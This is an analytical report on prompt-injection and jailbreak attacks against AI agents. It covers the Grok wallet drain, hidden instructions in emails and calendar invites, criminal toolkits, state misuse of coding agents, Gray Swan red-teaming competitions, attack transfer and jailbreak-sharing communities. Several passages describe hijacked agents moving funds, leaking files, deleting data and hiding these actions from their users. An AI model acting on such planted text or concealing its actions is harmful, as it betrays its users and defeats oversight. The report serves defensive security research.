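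A better-documented loss in May 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an automated trading agent. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), someone posted a message in Morse code that led the two systems to transfer three billion tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000. Bankrbot's service automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, so Grok's public posts could authorise payments. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* quotes the service's developer as saying that 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was still under discussion.

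The theft doesn't fit either kind of attacker neatly. One person chose one valuable target, as a persistent adversary would, but the attack was a message on a social network. The theft also has elements of both routes. The thief used Grok as any member of X could, which resembles misuse, but took money from someone else's wallet by getting one agent to instruct another, which is closer to hijacking.

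### Toolkits for sale

Criminals have also begun selling tools for hijacking agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, reports advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar invitations can work even if the victim never accepts them, because some calendars add invitations automatically and an assistant may then summarise them. In one example, the hidden text told the assistant to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions.

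Proofpoint, an email security company, calls these methods experimental. One of the tools put its instruction in a part of a PDF file that an agent might never process. The company's researchers also think that most criminals have little reason to switch to attacking agents while deceiving people still works so well. An advertisement may show only that a seller expects buyers, since sellers of phishing tools have long made money from beginners who earn little themselves. Still, someone with $150 and no technical skill could now start attacking agents.

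Underground sellers offer AI tools for carrying out attacks as well as ways to attack AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a July advertisement on an English-language forum offered MessiahGPT, a service that supposedly writes malicious software. Such a service may make its customers more dangerous, but it is not a tool for hijacking someone else's agent.

### Hidden text in email

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their company had seen in real emails were aimed at AI security scanners rather than at assistants that read their users' mail. The senders wanted to persuade the scanner that a phishing message was safe, so that it would reach a human victim. IT Brew describes a similar trick, in which senders add harmless passages in tiny print to make a message look innocent. Wescott, a researcher,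 told IT Brew that he had found a few dozen cases in one week but hadn't seen any of them work.

Microsoft (2026) shows how easily a count of suspicious emails can go wrong. Its researchers searched for emails containing instructions written in *tag characters*, which most programs don't display but an AI model can read. At first, the search also picked up the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which are encoded with the same characters. After the researchers excluded these emojis, the search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

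One ordinary phishing campaign aimed at human readers accounted for about 96% of the messages the search flagged, though on the graph it looked as if criminals had begun a huge attack on email assistants. When the researchers examined a sample, they found no hidden instructions. The messages offered business loans, and the senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that filters would fail to recognise them. The trick made little difference against Microsoft's own filters, which flagged more than 99% of the messages by other means.

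By October, someone was using the same characters to write instructions to agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud that Sublime Security (Scholten and Filar's company) had identified. Emails to financial controllers demanded about $88,000 for invoices from a cybersecurity company. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the recipients' own firms and made up earlier messages in the conversation. The emails looked like conventional invoice fraud to a human reader, but they also contained hidden instructions that an email agent could read.

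This campaign falls between mass and targeted fraud. The attackers knew whom to write to and whom to impersonate, but they could send much the same message to many companies. Adding the hidden text probably took them very little effort, and if no agent read it, the fraud could still work on a person. Criminals may well start attacking agents by adding text for them to frauds that already make money.

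### State-linked groups and the agents they use

Reports about states and professional criminals come mostly from AI companies. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The operators divided the job into small tasks that each seemed harmless, and told the agent they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a handful of important decisions. The agent also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

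The spies were the agent's own users, so this was misuse. They had to get past Claude's safeguards, but they could steal from organisations that had no AI agents.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, makes the same separation, covering AI first as a tool and then as a target. All of its state-linked cases involve AI as a tool. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Google's models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether its attack code worked. A group with suspected links to China ran agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company, using a memory system that recorded what the agents had learned about the target. Another attacker asked an AI model for the exact make and model of one important person's computer. The effort and the interest in a particular victim are typical of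 a persistent adversary, but none of these attackers was trying to take over the victim's agent.

Well-funded groups sometimes get around safeguards with simple methods. A group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told the model to act as a senior security auditor, much as a hobbyist might. Such groups have no reason to use a sophisticated method when a simple one works, so a crude jailbreak is weak evidence of a casual attacker.

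A single persistent adversary can look like a crowd. Google Threat Intelligence Group found two groups with links to China using or trying out software that registers accounts automatically or combines many accounts behind a single relay. They did this to get cheap access and survive bans. An AI company that counted accounts without linking them might record dozens of minor misusers instead of one organisation.

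In the second category, AI as a target, the attackers mostly went after the software around the model. Some distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent with extensive access to its user's computer. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their programs to AI models. It stole passwords and access keys and made money from them through ransomware and extortion gangs. TeamPCP had the skill of a persistent adversary but attacked a component many organisations shared, so one success could reach all of them. The group did not need to manipulate a model. Google's analysts had not seen attackers achieve a breakthrough against the core safeguards of leading models.

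OpenAI's public threat reports likewise describe influence operations that used AI as a tool. The company has banned accounts tied to Russian and Iranian operations, whose members used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments meant to deceive human readers.

### Why skilled attacks are hard to see

A search for known phrases will mostly miss injections that are worded differently. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they could miss instructions that are disguised, written in languages other than English, or placed inside images. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents, so that the program that builds the archive receives an ordinary page. Common Crawl contains little from behind login screens, and no public archive contains the mail in an executive's inbox.

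Searches that detect crude attacks more easily than skilled ones can greatly distort the record of who attacks agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crude attackers plant 10,000 injections and skilled attackers plant 100, and that a search catches half of the crude ones and 1% of the skilled ones. On average it will find 5,000 crude attacks and one skilled attack, when the true ratio is 100 to 1. There is also a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that it finds no skilled attacks. A larger search wouldn't correct the ratio, because skilled attacks would still be harder to detect.

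Targeted attacks leave fewer traces for other reasons. Several companies may notice the same mass campaign and share what they find, but a single victim may never learn what happened, particularly if the hidden text includes instructions for the agent to delete the evidence, as in Proofpoint's calendar example. A victim who finds out may prefer to keep quiet.

Company reports are also biased, partly in the opposite direction. An AI company can examine accounts on its own service, so it has a good chance of catching spies who use its agent as a tool. It sees much less when an outsider hijacks an agent that another firm built and runs. The lack of state-linked hijackings in Google's report may therefore reflect the limits of what Google can see as well as what states are doing. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a foreign intelligence service makes a more interesting report than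 a large number of amateurs. Several of the firms that describe email and web injections sell protection against them.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser. Skilled people can evidently hijack current products, but these demonstrations don't show how many others have tried it on a real victim.

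### What the evidence supports

The evidence for a crowd is strongest on the public web, where both large searches found mostly simple text and Khodayari and colleagues repeatedly found the same templates. But "crowd of attackers" overstates this evidence, since much of the text comes from site owners who want to be left alone. The payment pages, the toolkits and the October invoice fraud suggest that criminal interest in hijacking grew during 2026, although some of the apparent growth may come from more companies looking for it.

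State-linked groups use agents in their own operations, but it is unknown whether they also hijack other people's agents. The lack of public reports is weak evidence that they don't. The ratio of casual to persistent attackers can't be derived from these sources, because that would require counting separate decision-makers. The web searches count texts, the email companies count messages, and the AI companies describe selected cases.

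The companies that operate agents are in a better position to find out, because they could record how many outside texts their agents read, how many of those contained instructions and how often the agents followed them. Even then, a crowd of attackers would be easier to find than a single persistent one. In the example of the email assistant with 100,000 users, the fraudsters' messages would show up in the company's records as thousands of near copies. The group that wants one executive's files might test a message on its own subscription, then send it to her once, written in the style of a colleague. If it worked, the records would show her assistant opening files she was allowed to open.

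## Does risk grow more with numbers or with effort?

Nobody knows how many casual attackers there are for each persistent one, but the ratio matters only if a thousand attempts by a crowd carry a different risk from a thousand attempts by one group. Two large public competitions, in which people attacked AI agents for prize money, give some evidence of where it is wrong to treat the two risks as equal, as the simplest calculation does.

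### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. It passes 50% at the 139th attempt. If a better safeguard halves the chance of success per attempt, the attacker needs 277 attempts to pass 50%, which may take a patient group only a few more days.

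The formula contains the number of attempts but not the number of people. A thousand hobbyists who each try once are as likely to produce at least one success as one hobbyist who tries a thousand times.

It does matter whose assistant they attack. Suppose fraudsters send one message to each of 1,000 email assistants, including the executive's. They will almost certainly hijack at least one assistant, and five on average, but the chance that they hijack hers is only 0.5%. A group that makes all 1,000 attempts on her assistant has a 99% chance of hijacking it. The company that sells the assistant is equally likely to have an incident in both cases, but the executive is about 200 times as likely to be a victim in the second.

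Apart from this difference in aim, a crowd and a persistent adversary who make the same number of attempts pose the same risk if the formula's assumptions hold.

### Where the assumptions fail

A persistent adversary learns from failure, so p rises from one attempt to the next. The chance of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that attempt i succeeds. For example, an attacker whose success rate stays at 0.05% per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding within 400 attempts. If the rate starts at 0.05% and doubles after every hundred attempts, the chance is 53%. A crowd whose members don't communicate doesn't improve this way.

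People also differ in skill, which can favour the crowd because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Suppose one person in 100 succeeds half the time and everyone else always fails, which again gives an average of 0.5%. If 1,000 people each try once, the group probably includes about ten skilled people, and the chance of at least one success is still 99%. If one person picked at random tries 1,000 times, the chance is only 1%, because most people would fail however often they tried. A persistent adversary can make up for this by hiring a skilled person, which is easier for an intelligence service than for a lone enthusiast.

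A crowd is less likely to achieve any success when its members copy each other. Suppose 1,000 attempts use only 20 different texts, each pasted unchanged by 50 people, and a given text either always works or never does. The crowd has made only 20 independent attempts, and its chance of at least one success falls from 99% to under 10%. The average number of successes is still five, but they arrive in batches of 50, so the company usually sees no hijackings and occasionally sees many at once.

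A large collection of successful attacks may contain few different ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers aimed two automated attack tools at the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model to resist each collection, then attacked both copies with three unfamiliar methods. The copy trained on the larger collection failed on as many as 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy on at most 11.

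The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection mainly added copies. Forty tasks is a small sample, although three of the four setups gave the same pattern. The attackers were also programs, which may repeat themselves more than people do.

The formula also assumes that every task will give way eventually. Suppose instead that attackers can break only 35% of tasks, while the average success rate across all tasks is still 0.5%. The rate on a breakable task must then be 0.5% ÷ 0.35, or about 1.43%. For a task picked at random, the chance of success within n tries is:

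0.35 × (1 − (1 − 0.0143)ⁿ)

| Tries on one task | Every task equally breakable | Only 35% of tasks breakable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 39% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 35% |

The columns are almost identical at 10 tries, so you can't tell the two situations apart with a short test. By 1,000 tries, the chance is close to 100% in one column and has stopped rising in the other. This ceiling helps someone like the executive, whose attackers want one particular thing and may be unable to get it. It helps the company less, because a crowd that tries everything will find the tasks where attacks succeed.

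### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants acted as a *red team*, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They attacked 22 anonymized models in 44 simulated scenarios, which Gray Swan released in four weekly waves.

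The scenarios covered both routes of attack, misuse and hijacking. In one misuse scenario, the participant posed as a patient and tried to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. In one hijacking scenario, the participant planted text in a listing of local events to make a calendar assistant delete its user's appointments. Programs and AI models judged the results, and participants could appeal to a human at the Institute.

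Almost 2,000 people took part in the competition, and more than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The *attack success rate*, successful attempts divided by all attempts, was about 3.4%. Gray Swan reports that it ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model. Participants broke every model in every scenario, so the results provide no evidence that some tasks never break.

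Zou and colleagues found that hijacking (indirect attacks) succeeded more often than misuse (direct attacks), with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. Both rates are well above the overall rate per attempt, so they must be calculated from a different denominator, and only the comparison between them is useful. Even the comparison is rough, because the two types of attack involved different tasks.

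After the competition, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them against 19 models. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not taken part. The researchers measured *success within k tries*, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attacks worked:

- With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios.
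- With 10 attacks, most models came close to 100%.
- With 100 attacks, nearly all models failed in nearly all scenarios.

These figures roughly follow the formula, since an attacker with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But they apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. At the competition's ordinary success rate of 3.4%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be only 29%.

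Some of the successes were not what the organisers intended. One scenario forbade an agent to speak French, and a participant got it to repeat the word "week-end", which the French also use, a hundred times. The automatic judge counted this as a success. Zou and colleagues found several such cases when they checked a sample by hand, and they used a stricter judge to choose the attacks for the replay. What a participant learns by gaming the scoring may be no use to a real attacker.

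### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues describe the second competition, which Gray Swan held in late 2025. It tested only hijacking and, unlike the first, counted an attack only if the agent also hid what had happened. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI judge then scored the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 for concealment and sometimes for a false explanation. The reply had to score above 7.

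| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Misuse and hijacking | Hijacking |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). General ability did not fully explain the differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a difficult science test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

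The concealment rule makes the rates lower than a count of all harmful actions. Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts but satisfied the judge on concealment in only about a quarter of those cases. For irreversible harm, such as a leaked file, 2% is the better value of p, and using it raises the estimated chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 39% to 87%.

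### Steady successes on a minority of tasks

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) plotted the running total of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The lines are nearly straight, so the success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition. Several lines steepen for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective method and was reusing it. The researchers conclude that more effort always produced more successes, with no sign of a plateau.

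If every attempt had the same probability p of success, n attempts would bring np successes on average, which gives a straight line. But the line could also be straight if people learn, because those who improve raise the success rate while newcomers and people who have run out of easy targets lower it, and these effects could cancel. Separate lines for each participant would help to settle this, but the published ones combine everybody.

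The number of successful attacks can also keep rising even if no attack succeeds in most scenarios. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, and around 60 succeeded, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition (the organisers excluded four from a pilot round). If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt in every scenario, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 of the 37. Participants chose their own scenarios, so uneven attention may explain some of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

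The 24 unbroken scenarios may still be breakable. If attempts were spread evenly across scenarios, about 7,800 attempts on these 24 failed. At the usual 95% confidence level, their average success rate could still be as high as 0.04%, or one in 2,600. That rate would make little difference to a crowd making a few tries at each task, but it would give someone making 5,000 tries at one task about an 85% chance of success.

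A separate Gray Swan benchmark shows a similar flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The results fit much better if each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of tasks and no chance on the rest, which gives 34% at ten attempts. A gradual range from easy tasks to nearly impossible ones could produce much the same three numbers, so we can't conclude from them that any task is completely safe.

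The benchmark's ceiling of 63% is well above the 35% of scenarios that attackers broke in the competition. The two may not have used the same tasks, but the gap could mean that stronger attacks succeed on tasks where ordinary ones can't. If so, a skilled attacker has a higher chance per try and can also reach more of the things worth stealing.

An agent's setting can matter even more. In tests that VentureBeat describes, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Extra safeguards lowered the latter to 57.1%. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so here too some tasks seem to have been much harder than others.

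### Fifty people did most of the work

The top 50 of the Arena's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other participants averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

If the same 50 people top both lists, they succeeded about once in 31 attempts, as did everyone else, and their lead came from making sixty times as many attempts. Dziemian and colleagues write that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The busiest people may have been more skilled and chosen harder models or tasks, which would hide their advantage. But the totals are at least as good evidence of persistence as of talent. The Arena is also a poorer test of a casual crowd than its 464 entrants suggest, because most of the data comes from people who made many attempts.

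The earlier challenge also had outliers. Gray Swan profiled one joint winner, an application security specialist named Kameron, who had 924 unique successes, compared with an average of about 31 successes per participant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, reports 4,508 red teamers, of whom only 1,179 had any success.

Differences in skill are easier to see in the attacks people invented. Dziemian and colleagues searched for *universal attacks*, patterns that work on many tasks or models with little change. They grouped successful attacks that had nearly the same wording and kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios. Attacks in the largest group presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a false control panel, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

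Each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios consisted entirely of one person's attacks. The fifth group came from nine people and covered only three scenarios. So the crowd converged on one pattern, but the most widely useful patterns each came from an individual.

The simple formula leaves out one way the number of attackers matters. If only one of the 464 participants could find a particular pattern, a competition with half as many people would have had a 50% chance of missing it, however many attempts the others made. This may exaggerate how much depends on one person, since many participants start from the same known techniques and someone else might have found the pattern a week later. If the pattern gets out, many people who couldn't have invented it can also use it.

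The supply of capable attackers may be shrinking as the work becomes more technical. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, the targets were chatbots, and clever participants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now often means setting up web pages, files or images for it to read. Fredrikson still thinks that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

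### Attacks move from strong models to weak ones

The text an attacker uses to break one model may also work against others, which researchers call *transfer*. To measure it, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them against all 13 models and two more.

Of the 44 sampled attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks transferred from weaker to stronger models much less often. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the more vulnerable models, they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time.

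Zou and colleagues found the same tendency in the earlier competition, and that attacks transferred well between models from the same company. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that transfer to other models at 15% to 50%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports one-way transfer in the Arena data, which CAISI staff helped to analyse.

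Part of the explanation may be selection. An attack that breaks a strong model has already passed a hard test, so it will probably work on weaker models too. Success against a weak model is little evidence that an attack would work on a strong one, because the attack may not have met much resistance. Dziemian and colleagues also suggest that attacks on strong models exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which all models share.

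Attacks transfer more readily from strong models to weak ones than the reverse, which protects a well-defended agent from some of the crowd's discoveries. A hobbyist's success against a cheap chatbot is probably no immediate threat to such an agent. But a persistent adversary who breaks the strongest model gets a method that is likely to work on many weaker ones.

The protection is incomplete. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* refers to jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that worked directly on leading systems. The replays also used each text unchanged, but a patient attacker could practise on a weak model and then revise the text for a strong one. Participants in the Arena were free to do this, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that such borrowing between models may have inflated their transfer rates.

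An attack doesn't always work twice, even on the model it was made for. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks succeeded when repeated. A group that has tested a message on its own subscription therefore can't be sure it will work on the executive's assistant. If each message has a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two independent messages works, though the second also gives the executive another opportunity to notice.

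### How closely did participants resemble real attackers?

Participants in the Arena knew the conversation and the target action in advance, and they had other advantages that few real attackers share. They could watch how the agent reacted, revise the text and try again before submitting it for judgement. The organisers asked companies to switch off any additional input or output filters, to test the models alone. For most models, they also switched off extended reasoning before answering. In the replays, Kimi K2 was somewhat easier to break without this reasoning.

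Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn (one request and the agent's response), not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Treating the rates as an upper bound seems right for a crowd, whose members usually know little about the conversation they are interrupting and may also face filters.

This limit is less reliable for a persistent adversary, who can research the target and attack over several turns. A real group could plant one message to change what the agent does and a second to exploit the change. It may also have far more at stake than the Arena's participants, whose $40,000 in prizes averaged about $86 each. Someone who makes a living from industrial espionage would spend much more than that on one target.

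The data also has ordinary statistical weaknesses. The organisers ran each attack only once per model during the competition, so luck decided some results. They removed exact duplicates, but two texts that differed by one word still counted as separate attempts. The 272,000 attempts may therefore include the redundancy that Zorz describes and represent far fewer independent attempts.

### Later rounds and newer models

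Gray Swan has continued the competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan began a larger contest called IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes according to Kahn. Participants attack agents inside the software that companies use in their products, which should answer part of the objection about realism.

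The newest challenge in Gray Swan's tracker, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range was similar in the Arena a year earlier, but the tasks and the participants' methods have changed, so the similarity doesn't show that models have made no progress. At a 0.3% success rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success.

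Models have clearly improved on fixed benchmarks. The Decoder reports that attackers' success rate within 15 tries on a Gray Swan test of indirect injection fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios, though that result is compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

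A success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries could mean very different risks for the executive, depending on whether all tasks are equally breakable. If they are, each attempt succeeds about 0.13% of the time, and a group that made 1,000 independent attempts on her assistant would have a 74% chance of success. If instead 2% of tasks break easily and the rest never do, the group's chance would still be about 2% after 1,000 attempts, because it would succeed only if the file it wanted was behind one of the weak tasks.

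## What happens when attackers share what they find?

A persistent attacker may need weeks to find a method that works, but anyone who reads about it online can copy it in a minute. Sharing therefore links persistent attackers to the crowd, because many people can reuse an attack that a few found. In the public competitions, too, the most widely useful patterns each came from one person. The best records of how attacks spread concern jailbreaks, and therefore misuse. Much less is known about how people share text for hijacking agents, apart from the toolkits on sale and the templates that recur across the web.

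### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023?

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly based on labels that users had given them.

Jailbreaks were shared by 803 accounts, 632 of which did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted about nine each. If their posts didn't overlap, this 3.5% of accounts supplied roughly 18% of the collection. The busiest account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Several accounts may belong to one person, as with the accounts that AI companies ban.

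These figures don't include people who only read the posts. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, and its share of the collection came from 183 accounts. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how many of the other members copied a prompt and used it. It is reasonable to infer from the size of the audience that many people reuse what a few find, but nobody has counted the uses.

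The researchers also report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. They compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks, linked the pairs that were sufficiently alike, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts, appeared in seven places and lasted 208 days.

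Shen and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak spreads further when it works, but their own tests support this only weakly. Against an early version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 largest clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time and a sample from the other clusters succeeded 64.4% of the time, so a less widely shared jailbreak could be nearly as effective.

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites that collect them an average of 23 days later. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The people sharing it had asked others not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. By the autumn of 2023 the usual order was changing. From September, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks in the collection, and two of the largest clusters appeared on only one site.

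### Do shared jailbreaks still work?

To measure how well the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited its models from answering, and checked the questions by hand. They combined each question with each of 55 prompts from the largest clusters and tested every combination five times. They then repeated the tests on later versions of GPT-3.5, adding a sample of 129 prompts from the remaining clusters.

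| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Question alone | Largest clusters, average | Largest clusters, best prompt | Other clusters, average | Other clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The figures in the first column are high because the model readily answered some of the forbidden questions, such as requests for financial advice. The March version answered questions about illegal activity 5% of the time without a jailbreak and 52% of the time with one.

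By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add one and one when the question came with one of these prompts, so the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Slightly rewording the best prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, which suggests that the safeguard detected particular wordings better than the methods behind them. Three unchanged prompts from the less popular clusters still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of those came from Discord.

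Success rates were much lower two years later. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, with 43% from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. They describe Discord as the place where jailbreaks start, but they took a single snapshot and did not track prompts between sites, so the percentages show only where their system found each one.

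Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, including translations and emotional appeals, and tested the rewrites on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which was more vulnerable than older Claude models. In another 45% of attempts, the model complied partly or ambiguously. They also report success rates of 11% and 17% for two groups of prompts in a smaller set of about 22,000 tests, but don't reconcile these with the 2.0%.

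A low average success rate understates the risk, because many of the 71 rewritings were probably useless and a real attacker would drop them. Each model was tested on 14,058 combinations (198 prompts in 71 versions each). Against the most resistant model, 0.6% of these succeeded, or about 84, and people on a forum need to find and share only one of them.

Only 17% of the rewriting methods succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one company's models, so a shared jailbreak may be of little use against a different product.

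Gasmi and colleagues rated none of the 198 prompts as high-risk, and they suggest that the most dangerous jailbreaks stay in private channels. That is plausible, but a search of public forums can't confirm it. The rating is an average of three scores out of 100, for potential harm, sophistication and popularity, so a crude, little-known jailbreak could be very harmful and still miss the top category. For example, a prompt that scored 100 for harm and 20 for each of the others would average 47, which counts as moderate.

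0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reports of jailbreaks, tests each new model against its catalogue of known ones. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. The test of Fable 5 ended early, so 11 is a minimum. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be converted to success rates, and the jailbreaks that researchers sell to 0DIN may be better than those on a typical forum. Still, a known jailbreak was much less likely to work on Fable 5 than on its predecessors, and a patient attacker with access to the whole catalogue would have had at least 11 jailbreaks that worked on the first day.

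### Bans and private groups

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had grown to more than 229,000 users, about 17 times its size in Shen and colleagues' data. Reddit then banned it without warning, under a rule that usually covers interference with normal use of the site, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Some of its users moved to Discord, and others took their prompts to decentralised platforms. The social network X changed its terms, effective January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls.

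Many of the forum's 229,000 members may have joined out of curiosity and never tried an attack, so its size is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Banning a forum probably reduces casual misuse, because fewer people come across a working jailbreak by accident. It does less to stop committed members, who know where the others have gone. It may also make their work harder for defenders to see, as with the Discord prompts that took 142 days to reach Reddit.

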